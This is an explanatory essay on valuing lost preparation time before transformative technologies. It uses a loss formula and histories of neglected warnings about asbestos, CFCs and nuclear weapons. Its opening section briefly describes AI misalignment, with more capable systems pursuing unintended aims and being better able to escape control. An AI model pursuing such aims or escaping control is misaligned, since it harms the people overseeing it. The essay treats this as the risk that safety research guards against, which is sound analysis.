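# The cost of preparing late for transformative technologies, and how to value lost lead time

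## What is lost when preparation starts late

The cost of late preparation for a technology is the harm that an earlier start would have prevented, minus whatever people gained by waiting. Preparation is the work people do before a technology arrives to reduce its harm, such as doing research, building institutions, passing laws, stockpiling supplies, and making plans. Arrival is the date by which they must finish that work for it to be effective, and lead time is the time they have before then.

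Economists who study pollution estimate a closely related quantity called the cost of inaction. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, equate it with the benefits that proper controls would bring. Their first example is leaded petrol. Refiners began adding lead to motor fuel in the 1920s, although less harmful additives existed, and developed countries took many decades to start phasing it out. The cost of inaction in this case is the damage to children's brains that a different additive would have prevented, excluding any harm petrol would have done anyway.

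Much of the current interest in lost time comes from artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, uses the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. On the six measures of human well-being and power that Open Philanthropy charted, the industrial revolution outweighed the Black Death and both world wars. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that other writers use the term more loosely, for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Anyone estimating a loss has to say which definition they are using, because the stakes differ so much.

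Open Philanthropy also suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed, though most had yet to occur. If AI follows that pattern, arrival in the sense above comes well before the visible upheaval, and people who count their lead time up to the upheaval will overestimate it.

The central danger in the AI literature is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models competing AI companies and treats this danger as growing with capability, because a more capable system is more likely to pursue such aims and better able to escape control. Preparation includes developing methods to give models the intended goals, see what happens inside them, and test them.

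### Three meanings of delay

"Delay costs lives" is a sentence on which people who disagree about everything else could agree, because "delay" has three meanings.

When people start preparing later than they should have, they have less lead time to use, because the technology's arrival date does not change.

Delaying a technology's arrival adds lead time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments postpone the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this delay as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that postponing superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare".

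A slowdown may add less lead time than its own length. *How to think about slowing AI* warns that progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a temporary pause, so that a year's pause postpones arrival by less than a year and the final stretch goes faster. Extra months can even do harm if dangerous systems are already in use. Gan calls the hazard avoided by one more month of delay the "value of a month" and shows that it can be negative. Slower development gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure at each level. If nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, the delay only adds exposure.

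**Late benefits** are the benefits people miss while they wait for a useful technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, though the essay still argues for slowing down. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also counts delaying the benefits of safe superintelligence as a real downside of restraint.

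Slowing a technology delays both its arrival and its benefits, while preparing late for it delays neither. The death of a patient waiting for a cure is therefore a reason against slowing AI, but not against having started safety research ten years earlier, unless that research would itself have slowed the technology.

### Lead time and competitive lead

A developer's competitive lead is the amount of time it is ahead of its rivals. It belongs to one company or country, whereas everyone the technology will affect shares the same lead time. A society may have ten years of lead time while the leading company is three months ahead of the next one.

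A competitive lead is valuable because the front-runner can slow down unilaterally and do safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." The size of the lead limits how much time this provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted altogether. That year may be all the time available for safety work that only the front-runner can do, on its own newest models, however early the first warning came.

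Lead time and competitive lead can move in opposite directions. If all the leading companies agreed to slow down today, dangerous AI would arrive later, which adds lead time, but the companies behind them would close the gap, which uses up competitive lead. *How to think about slowing AI* judges such an agreement bad because it uses up that lead, and prefers that leading companies coordinate to slow down shortly before they build dangerous systems. *Slowing AI* describes the same trade-off, noting that a lead used now is not available later. One reader's reply to *How to think about slowing AI* argues that rivals may not catch up, because without the leaders nobody gains practical experience with the largest systems, and a field that falls out of fashion can stall for years. In either case, an estimate that adds a company's lost lead over its rivals to society's lost preparation time mixes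 two different quantities, even if both are measured in months.

### The loss formula

Let the clock start on the justified-action date, the date from which the evidence then available made preparation worth its cost. The loss from starting late is

L = S × [r(T − d) − r(T)] × u − W

where

- S is what is at stake, in lives, money or some other unit;
- r(t) is the risk that remains after t years of preparation;
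- T is the lead time available, from the justified-action date to arrival;
- d is the lost time, from the justified-action date to the start of real preparation;
- u is the chance that people would have used the lost time, had they begun earlier;
- W is what waiting gained, such as knowledge and deferred spending, in the same unit as S.

With the late start, people prepare for T − d years and face a risk of r(T − d). If they had begun on time, they would have used the extra d years with probability u, reducing the risk to r(T), and wasted them with probability 1 − u, leaving the risk at r(T − d). The late start therefore raises the expected risk by u × [r(T − d) − r(T)]. Multiplying this increase by the stakes gives the expected loss, and subtracting W gives the net loss.

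In a hypothetical case, a technology puts 1,000,000 lives at stake and arrives ten years after preparation was first justified. People let three of those years pass, which leaves a risk of 11 percent instead of the 8 percent that ten years of preparation would have left. There was a 50 percent chance that people would have used the three years. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × (0.11 − 0.08) × 0.5, or 15,000 lives, before subtracting W, the amount saved by waiting. If waiting saved the equivalent of 5,000 lives, the net loss, L, is 10,000. If it saved 20,000, L is negative and waiting was the better choice.

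The formula includes r only because preparation can change the risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If the probability were fixed, r would be the same for every t, the bracket would be zero, and losing preparation time would do no harm.

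### How well anyone knows the terms

The least known term is usually the difference in the bracket, which is how much the extra years of work would have reduced the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calls the productivity of safety research a "number that nobody knows". Extra time is valuable only if research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

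In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge must cut the most advanced model's hazard by a factor of about 57 to bring it under a ceiling of roughly 1 percent risk a month. If a company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving of the hazard takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2. If the research is half as productive, the full reduction takes about 34 months, longer than the 30 the scenario allows for all of development. The starting figures are illustrative judgments that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, not experimental results.

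Published figures for the bracket also use different units. In Gan's paper on competing companies, one more month of delay at racing speed is worth "8.3 percent", meaning a cut of 0.083 in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the whole period). A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so if the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, the extra month lowers it to about 73 percent. A reader who put 8.3 percentage points into the formula would overstate the loss almost fourfold.

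T can be nearly as hard to estimate before arrival. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites forecasts for one part of T, the period from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Advocates of early action tend to overlook u, but Amodei did not. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if "we used that time to advance alignment". Leaded petrol shows why that condition matters. Safer additives were available, but nobody could patent them, and Andersen and Clubb argue that the industry neglected them because it would have lost profits. Warning the same companies earlier might have changed very little if their incentives had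 stayed the same.

The estimated size of the stakes S can depend on the estimator's method. Andersen and Clubb report that an American study valued the harm from a gram of lead at 8 US cents (in 1983 money) and a European study valued it at 5.90 euros (in 2004 money). The American economists discounted the children's future earnings at 10 percent a year, while the Europeans did not discount them.

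The remaining term, W, is partly what economists call option value, the gain from postponing a costly or irreversible step until one knows more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that a common argument for disregarding W, that under-preparation is so much worse than over-preparation, can justify almost any level of spending when taken to extremes. The formula shows where this argument goes wrong. S multiplies the *change* in risk, so a vast S cannot by itself produce a loss. It does make tiny changes matter: with eight billion lives at stake and u at 1, a difference of one in 100,000 comes to 80,000 expected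 lives. But such an estimate depends almost entirely on the change in risk, which nobody has measured.

### The steps of an estimate

The European Union's environment agency asked for each case study in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) to date the warnings, then show how people used or ignored them, and then describe the costs and benefits. That order is sensible, but a full estimate of lost time needs a few more steps.

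1. Find the warning date, on which a credible warning first reached people who could act on it.
2. Find the justified-action date, using only the evidence that existed at the time.
3. Count the years from the justified-action date to arrival (T) and to the start of real preparation (d).
4. List the work that people could have done in the lost years, and judge how likely they were to do it (u).
5. Describe the counterfactual, the history in which preparation began on time, and estimate the remaining risk in both histories.
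6. Multiply the difference in risk by S and by u.
7. Subtract W, which may turn the loss into a gain.
8. Put a price on the result if a decision requires one, and state the discount rate.

### Why the date of a warning says nothing about cost

No time is lost until the evidence justifies preparation, which can be years after a warning. The formula therefore leaves out the warning date, although people who argue that the world has wasted its time often start with an old warning and sometimes offer nothing else. Even when the two dates coincide and everyone agrees on how many years were lost, the harm from the delay can be almost any size. In each row below, 1,000,000 lives are at stake, the warning came on the same day, and people lost the same three years.

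| Invented case | r(T − d) | r(T) | u | W | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above, with W at zero | 11% | 8% | 0.5 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Arrival is 30 years away instead of ten | 4.2% | 4% | 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Nobody was likely to use the time | 11% | 8% | 0.05 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Early work would have been useless | 8% | 8% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting taught people a great deal | 11% | 8% | 0.5 | 20,000 | −5,000 |

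The row on useless early work corresponds to a serious position about AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing AI, that safety work may achieve very little when people do it far ahead of time. *Slowing AI* gives some reasons to think that time is worth more shortly before dangerous systems appear, because researchers then have stronger models to help them and a clearer idea of what those systems will look like, and governments are paying attention. It adds that the size of the difference is unclear even for particular goals. If it is large, wasting six months just before arrival could be a greater loss than a decade of inaction after a warning that came a generation too soon.

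## Early warnings that were dismissed, and how to date them

The first step of an estimate is to date the warning, which can be difficult. Historians who have read the same British factory reports disagree by almost thirty years about when the country first had a serious warning about asbestos.

The way to see what such a dispute is about is to write a dated record, with an entry for each warning, inquiry, refusal and measure. Every entry answers the same questions:

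1. What did the person write or say, in the original words, and when?
2. What evidence did they have?
3. Who received the warning, and could those people act on it?
4. What did they do?
5. What reason did they give for not doing more?

The finished record also gives the dates of first action and effective action, which can be decades apart. First action is the earliest binding rule made to reduce the harm, so informal pressure and planning do not count. Effective action is the first measure broad enough to prevent most of the harm still to come.

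Inquiries that found nothing are easy to leave out of the record, but they belong there because they show what officials believed at the time. So does private knowledge, which may be much older than public knowledge but often comes to light only in court. Geoffrey Tweedale based *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust*, his history of a British asbestos company, on an archive released in American litigation. For any early warning, including one about AI, the record should also note what other dangers the recipients were hearing about. Anyone who searches old documents for a danger now known to be real will probably find somebody who mentioned it, but the search alone cannot show how prominent that warning was at the time.

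### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that Canadian companies began mining on a large scale in 1879. Its dust causes asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen). People learned of these diseases decades apart, so each needs its own warning date.

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, measures the delay from 1898. That year Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos particles were sharp and jagged like glass, and that the effects of breathing them in any quantity "have been found to be injurious". Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* counts 126 years from her report to the American ban of 2024.

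In *Too little, too late* (1998), the historian Peter Bartrip says he thinks this date relies too much on hindsight. He points out that asbestos was one of four dusty trades in the 1898 report. Gee and Greenberg and Scientific American both credit Deane with the line about their "easily demonstrated danger", but it came from her superior, Adelaide Anderson, and covered all four trades together. The following year's report gave asbestos fewer than six lines in 536 pages, and the leading books on occupational disease hardly mentioned it for another two decades. Bartrip finds no compelling evidence before the late 1920s, and no contemporary who accused the inspectors of delay.

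Bartrip is right that the 1898 warning about asbestos dust was faint, but it did reach someone who could act on it. Thomas Legge, the government's medical inspector, had examined the dust under a microscope himself. Deane also explained that reliable comparative statistics of deaths would settle the matter, but that the inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. Nobody collected them for thirty years. Legge later wrote that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed", a remark Bartrip regards as ordinary hindsight. The 1898 warning is most fairly recorded as credible enough to justify counting the deaths, but not yet a ban.

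A second chance to act came in 1906, when Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who had worked in the fibre-combing room of an asbestos factory. The man said that he was one of ten people working there when he started, and that the other nine had all died at around thirty. Murray had only the patient's word for this, and he added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked whether the nine had died. In the same year, a French inspector reported deaths at an asbestos textile factory. Gee and Greenberg put the number at about 50, while Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001) gives 16 in the first five years, so the figure needs checking against the French report.

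By 1911 the British Factory Department had some evidence, from workers and from experiments on rats, that asbestos dust was harmful, and its inspectors pressed companies to install exhaust ventilation. Two later inquiries, the second in 1917, found too little evidence to justify further action, and the department never published the 1917 results. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They may have been willing to act on a suspicion because they would have had to pay for the deaths.

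Newman Taylor, in *The Asbestos Story*, dates public awareness to 1924, when Nellie Kershaw, who had spun asbestos yarn in Rochdale, died of scarred lungs at 33. Her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. Four years later, a similar case in a Glasgow hospital led Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, to examine 363 asbestos workers, a survey Deane had lacked the means to do. He found asbestosis in about a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. The government issued dust regulations at the end of 1931, less than four years after the Glasgow case, and most of the delay in this part of the story came before Merewether's survey.

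Merewether gave several reasons why the disease had gone unnoticed for so long. The industry was small (3,762 workers in the 1921 census), the illness developed slowly and looked like tuberculosis, and inspectors no longer saw sick workers once they left the factories.

The regulations were a first action but not an effective one. They covered the dustiest factory processes and left out most people who installed or handled the finished products, and Gee and Greenberg count only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Bartrip argues that the rules worked, because recorded asbestosis deaths only doubled between 1931 and 1957 while asbestos imports rose by more than 600 percent. This comparison is too favorable to the rules, because asbestosis usually takes ten years or more to appear. The people who died in 1957 had fallen ill from the dust of earlier years, so that year's imports are a poor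 measure of their exposure. The epidemiologist Richard Doll provides better support for Bartrip's view. He studied the Rochdale workers in the 1950s and concluded that the factories had become safer.

Doll also found that men exposed for twenty years or more had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. Turner Brothers, the asbestos manufacturer that employed him for the study, tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. Doctors had been reporting cases since the 1930s, and the German authorities had accepted the link in 1938 and made the disease compensable in 1943. According to Prospect, the British government had temporarily taken over Turner Brothers' parent company during the war to guarantee supplies. It did not compensate workers for the cancer until thirty years after Doll published, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

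The warning about mesothelioma was much clearer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published 47 cases and traced all but two to asbestos. Some patients' only exposure was playing on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, though it took about forty years to appear. By 1964 most experts accepted the cause, so a Dutch estimate of what an earlier ban would have saved starts in 1965.

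By now the main argument for continuing to use asbestos was that it was too useful to give up. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, wrote in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered and was often irreplaceable. Gee and Greenberg reply that doctors were poor judges of whether it could be replaced, since many American oil refineries had been using mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s. Murray (1990), a different doctor of that name, still held in the chronology *Asbestos* that asbestos had uses worth keeping if they were properly controlled.

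Britain tightened its asbestos rules in 1969 without taking cancer into account. The government did much more after a 1982 television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at an asbestos plant. It adopted a total ban in 1998, effective the following year. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989, but a manufacturer backed by trade associations defeated the rule in court on procedural grounds, and the agency did not issue a ban until 2024.

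Measuring the delay up to the date of a ban overstates it, because most use may have ended by then. Asbestos imports into the European Union fell from above 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 by 1993, well before most of the bans.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper warning that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

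Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, describe what followed. The paper itself caused little reaction. Later that year Rowland and Molina called publicly for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray, and consumers began boycotting them. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries then restricted CFCs in spray cans, and by 1978 North American manufacturers had stopped this use except for essential purposes such as medical products. Whether the warning is dated from the paper or the appeal makes no difference when the delay lasts many years, but it could matter a great deal in a crisis lasting months.

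The industry replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. There were grounds for doubt in 1975. Willi and colleagues concede that scientists did not universally accept the theory, that nobody had a credible estimate of costs and benefits, and that even those who accepted it did not expect noticeable damage until the middle of the twenty-first century. Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's environmental council after 26 years at DuPont, disagreed with the industry in 1976: "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty."

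For several years after the spray-can restrictions, little more happened, and growth in other uses cancelled out the reduction. Then in May 1985 the British scientists Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted. An American satellite had been measuring ozone since the late 1970s. According to a popular story, its data processing threw away the low readings as errors. RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, calls this mostly true. The software flagged any value below 180 units as suspect, and before 1983 there had never been one below 200. Measurements that nobody has recognised as a warning should therefore be recorded as evidence, not used as the warning date.

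In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman wrote that governments did not show they had grasped the seriousness of the problem until March 1989, when ministers meeting in Brussels accepted a complete phase-out. He attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

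Thirteen years passed between the warning and the Montreal Protocol, and the journalist Michael Brooks (2012) argues in *Sherwood Rowland* that science was not enough and that action needs a disaster. The dates support only part of this. Several countries restricted spray cans years before anyone saw the ozone hole, and governments agreed on a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months before the paper reporting the hole appeared. The hole probably explains why binding limits followed so quickly, but it doesn't explain the framework treaty that preceded them.

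The thirteen-year delay over CFCs was still short compared with the delay over asbestos, mostly for reasons other than better judgement. In 1976 cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58 percent of CFC sales. Other propellants already existed, and shoppers could buy something else, whereas an asbestos spinner who feared the dust had to give up her job. CFCs also threatened everyone, including customers and legislators in the countries that made them, while the early asbestos deaths occurred one at a time and out of sight, among a few thousand workers. Atmospheric scientists could test the theory by measuring gases, without waiting for people to die. And the United Nations Environment Programme, founded in 1972, had begun organising work on protecting the atmosphere by 1975, so an international body was already dealing with the problem when the evidence became stronger.

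Willi and colleagues calculate that even an immediate response to the 1974 warning would have been too late to avoid the ozone hole, because of the CFCs already used. The lead time for preventing the hole had run out before anyone knew of the danger, though acting sooner after the warning could have made the hole smaller.

### Planning for nuclear weapons

Warnings about the atomic bomb came before the bomb was built. Roosevelt discussed "after-war control" with his science adviser Vannevar Bush in October 1941, but nobody followed it up, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The better warning date is 1944, because that is when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr put a specific argument to the two leaders who could act on it.

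Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the secret British and American project that autumn. He knew many Soviet physicists, and a recollection in The New York Review of Books describes him as certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. He expected an arms race and wanted the allies to start discussing joint control with the Soviet Union before the bomb existed. He met Churchill in May 1944. In a July memorandum, later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without an agreement any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He met Roosevelt in August.

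In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an agreement on its control. Churchill's copy of their agreement, the Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), calls for the utmost secrecy and for steps to ensure that Bohr leaks nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wanted Britain and America to keep the weapon to themselves and use it to secure the peace.

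The warning may not have been understood. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, describes a meeting a few days later at which the President worried about whether Bohr could be trusted and how a Supreme Court justice had learned of the project. Bush thought Bohr wanted the British and Americans to control the bomb and use that control to keep the peace, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. A record showing only that a warning was delivered may be weak evidence of what the recipient understood.

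Bush and his colleague James Conant independently reached a conclusion much like Bohr's. In late September they told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, and proposed an international body with access to every nuclear laboratory and plant. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed this proposal to Roosevelt. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviets would need twenty years, but they tested their first bomb in 1949. On his estimate, a delay in negotiating would have seemed to do almost no harm.

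In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar nuclear policy. The next month a committee of Chicago scientists chaired by James Franck warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place, but the government did not take this advice. The Interim Committee recommended telling the Soviets about the bomb and raising the possibility of future talks. However, in July Truman told Stalin, who already knew about the bomb from his spies, only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

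Serious proposals came after Hiroshima. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, shaped largely by Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the materials and facilities needed to make bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and presented the plan in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise, and the plan was dead by early 1947. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* continues the history to 1957, when a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work on partial measures.

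How much did the refusal of 1944 cost? Nobody can say, and the difficulty goes deeper than missing documents.

Estimating the loss requires the probability that an earlier approach would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure of 1946 had more than one sufficient cause. If those causes were already present in 1944, Bohr's plan would have failed too, and refusing it made no difference. But they also note that mistrust between the allies had been growing since early 1945, which suggests that an earlier offer had a better chance. This can't be tested, because there is no other case in which two superpowers started talking earlier.

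Even the direction of the effect of an offer in 1944 is uncertain. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway, reports that Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency about their own before the first American test. The offer could have reached Stalin before he committed to a crash programme, or it could have convinced him that the bomb was real and brought the Soviet weapon forward.

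The harm from a nuclear arms race is also hard to value. Death certificates record asbestos deaths, and chemists can calculate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs destroys, but the worst result of an arms race, a nuclear war, has not happened. To value the loss, an analyst would have to estimate the probability of such a war in both actual history and an alternative one, then subtract any wars that nuclear weapons may have deterred. Spending on arsenals can be counted, but it was not the harm that worried Bohr.

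### The dates compared

The table uses the earliest defensible warning for each harm. Dating the asbestosis warning to 1924 instead of 1898 would shorten both asbestosis intervals by 26 years.

| Case | Warning | First action | Effective action | Years from warning to first and effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, Britain | 1898, inspectors' report | 1931, dust regulations | 1999, ban in force | 33 and 101 |
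| Mesothelioma, Britain | 1960, South African cases | 1982–84, tighter limits and licensing | 1999, ban in force | 22–24 and 39 |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland | by 1978, North American spray cans | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4 and 13 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1944, Bohr | No international rule before the Soviet test of 1949 | None before the Soviet test of 1949 | Neither came in time |

The nuclear case shows why planning should not count as action. Bush and Conant were drafting ideas for international control within months of Bohr's first approach, but governments still had no agreement when a second country acquired the bomb.

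### Why people dismissed the warnings

All these warnings proved right, but people dismiss mistaken warnings for much the same reasons. Finding one of these reasons in an argument against preparation is therefore grounds for checking whether anyone has looked properly at the evidence on that point, not proof that the danger is real.

The most persistent reason for dismissing early warnings is that the harm appears late. Asbestos diseases take between ten and forty years to develop, so the available evidence always comes from older and usually dustier workplaces. A manager can always answer that conditions have improved, and only the health of another generation of workers can prove him wrong. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray made the argument in 1906, and at a conference in 1964 a study of the Rochdale factory suggested that the danger might have been "completely eliminated".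 Survivors made the argument more convincing. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded everyone the dust had killed.

Concentrated interests also delayed action, though unevenly. Turner Brothers' profits reached almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the costs of the disease. Yet in Bartrip's account of the 1931 regulations, manufacturers helped design the ventilation and obtained only minor concessions, at a time when the remedy was a better extractor fan. They had more reason to resist after the cancer findings, when the remedy might be to stop selling asbestos. In the nuclear case, the interest was a government's own. James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's Secretary of State, wanted to use the American monopoly to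 make the Soviets easier to deal with.

A demand for proof is reasonable if somebody is collecting the proof. DuPont made its promise to stop production conditional on evidence, which atmospheric scientists were already working to obtain, so the demand could eventually be met. The British inquiry of 1917 asked for evidence against asbestos, found none, and assigned nobody to look for more, so the lack of proof could have continued indefinitely. In the case of nuclear control, the only possible proof that an arms race would happen was the arms race itself.

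Some problems were nobody's responsibility. British factory inspectors were responsible for asbestos factories, but many of the most heavily exposed people were insulation workers on building sites and in shipyards. The cancer researcher Julian Peto called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake". Secrecy made matters worse in the case of the atomic bomb. Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park agreement to none of his advisers, and when he died in April 1945, Truman took over the decision about international control without knowing that Roosevelt had already made it.

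## Whether the warning justified action at the time

That a warning later proved right does not show that people should have acted when they first heard it. Preparation was worth its cost from the first day on which

p × B > C

where p is the chance, on the evidence then available, that the danger is real, B is the loss that preparing would avoid if it is real, and C is the cost of preparing. That day is the justified-action date. (In the loss formula, r already allows for the chance that the warning is wrong, so p should not be multiplied in a second time.)

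The date when a warning first justified action depends on the measure, because C varies from one measure to another. Counting deaths costs far less than banning a product, so the 1898 asbestos report could justify a count but not a ban. A date therefore means little unless the analyst says which measure it applies to.

A fair estimate of p uses only documents that existed on the day in question, including those by sceptics. The analyst should note any odds or insurance terms offered at the time, then list the other ways events could have gone and judge how well the same evidence fits each. For obscure cases, a better method is to disguise the names and give the file to someone who does not know the outcome. Memoirs and later interviews are poor evidence of p, because people who know the outcome misjudge how likely it was.

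### Hindsight bias

Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so most of these four groups received false information. Every student then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

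Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four outcomes each, and in all 24 comparisons, students who heard that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the news multiplied its estimated odds, so hindsight is a particular problem when studying disasters that seemed unlikely before they happened.

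Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. One sentence in the passage described British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not heard the outcome, the increase was 8.7 points. In related work, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

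FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 study and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, also examined depressive symptoms and reported its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. Hundreds of other papers report hindsight bias in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so it very probably exists, but its size is too uncertain for an analyst to correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from an estimate.

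### Which warnings people remember

Even an analyst without hindsight bias can overestimate p by considering only famous warnings. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings, each with a 5 percent chance of being right. About ten come true, and historians write books about those ten. A reader of those books will conclude that such warnings are nearly always right and that officials who ignore them are nearly always foolish.

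Every case in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* is a warning that people neglected. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), explain that the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Critics of regulation have compiled lists of health scares that they believe came to nothing. Neither kind of list shows how often warnings are right. To find that out, someone would have to list warnings before their outcomes were known, for example by taking every new hazard reported in one journal in one year and following them all up.

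### Counting false alarms

A false alarm is a warning that led to costly action against a danger that was not real. Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms for the second *Late lessons* volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most from a handful of works. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

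| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm on which regulators did not act | 11 | Autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the American warning label on saccharin, the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a leaf blight returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precaution.

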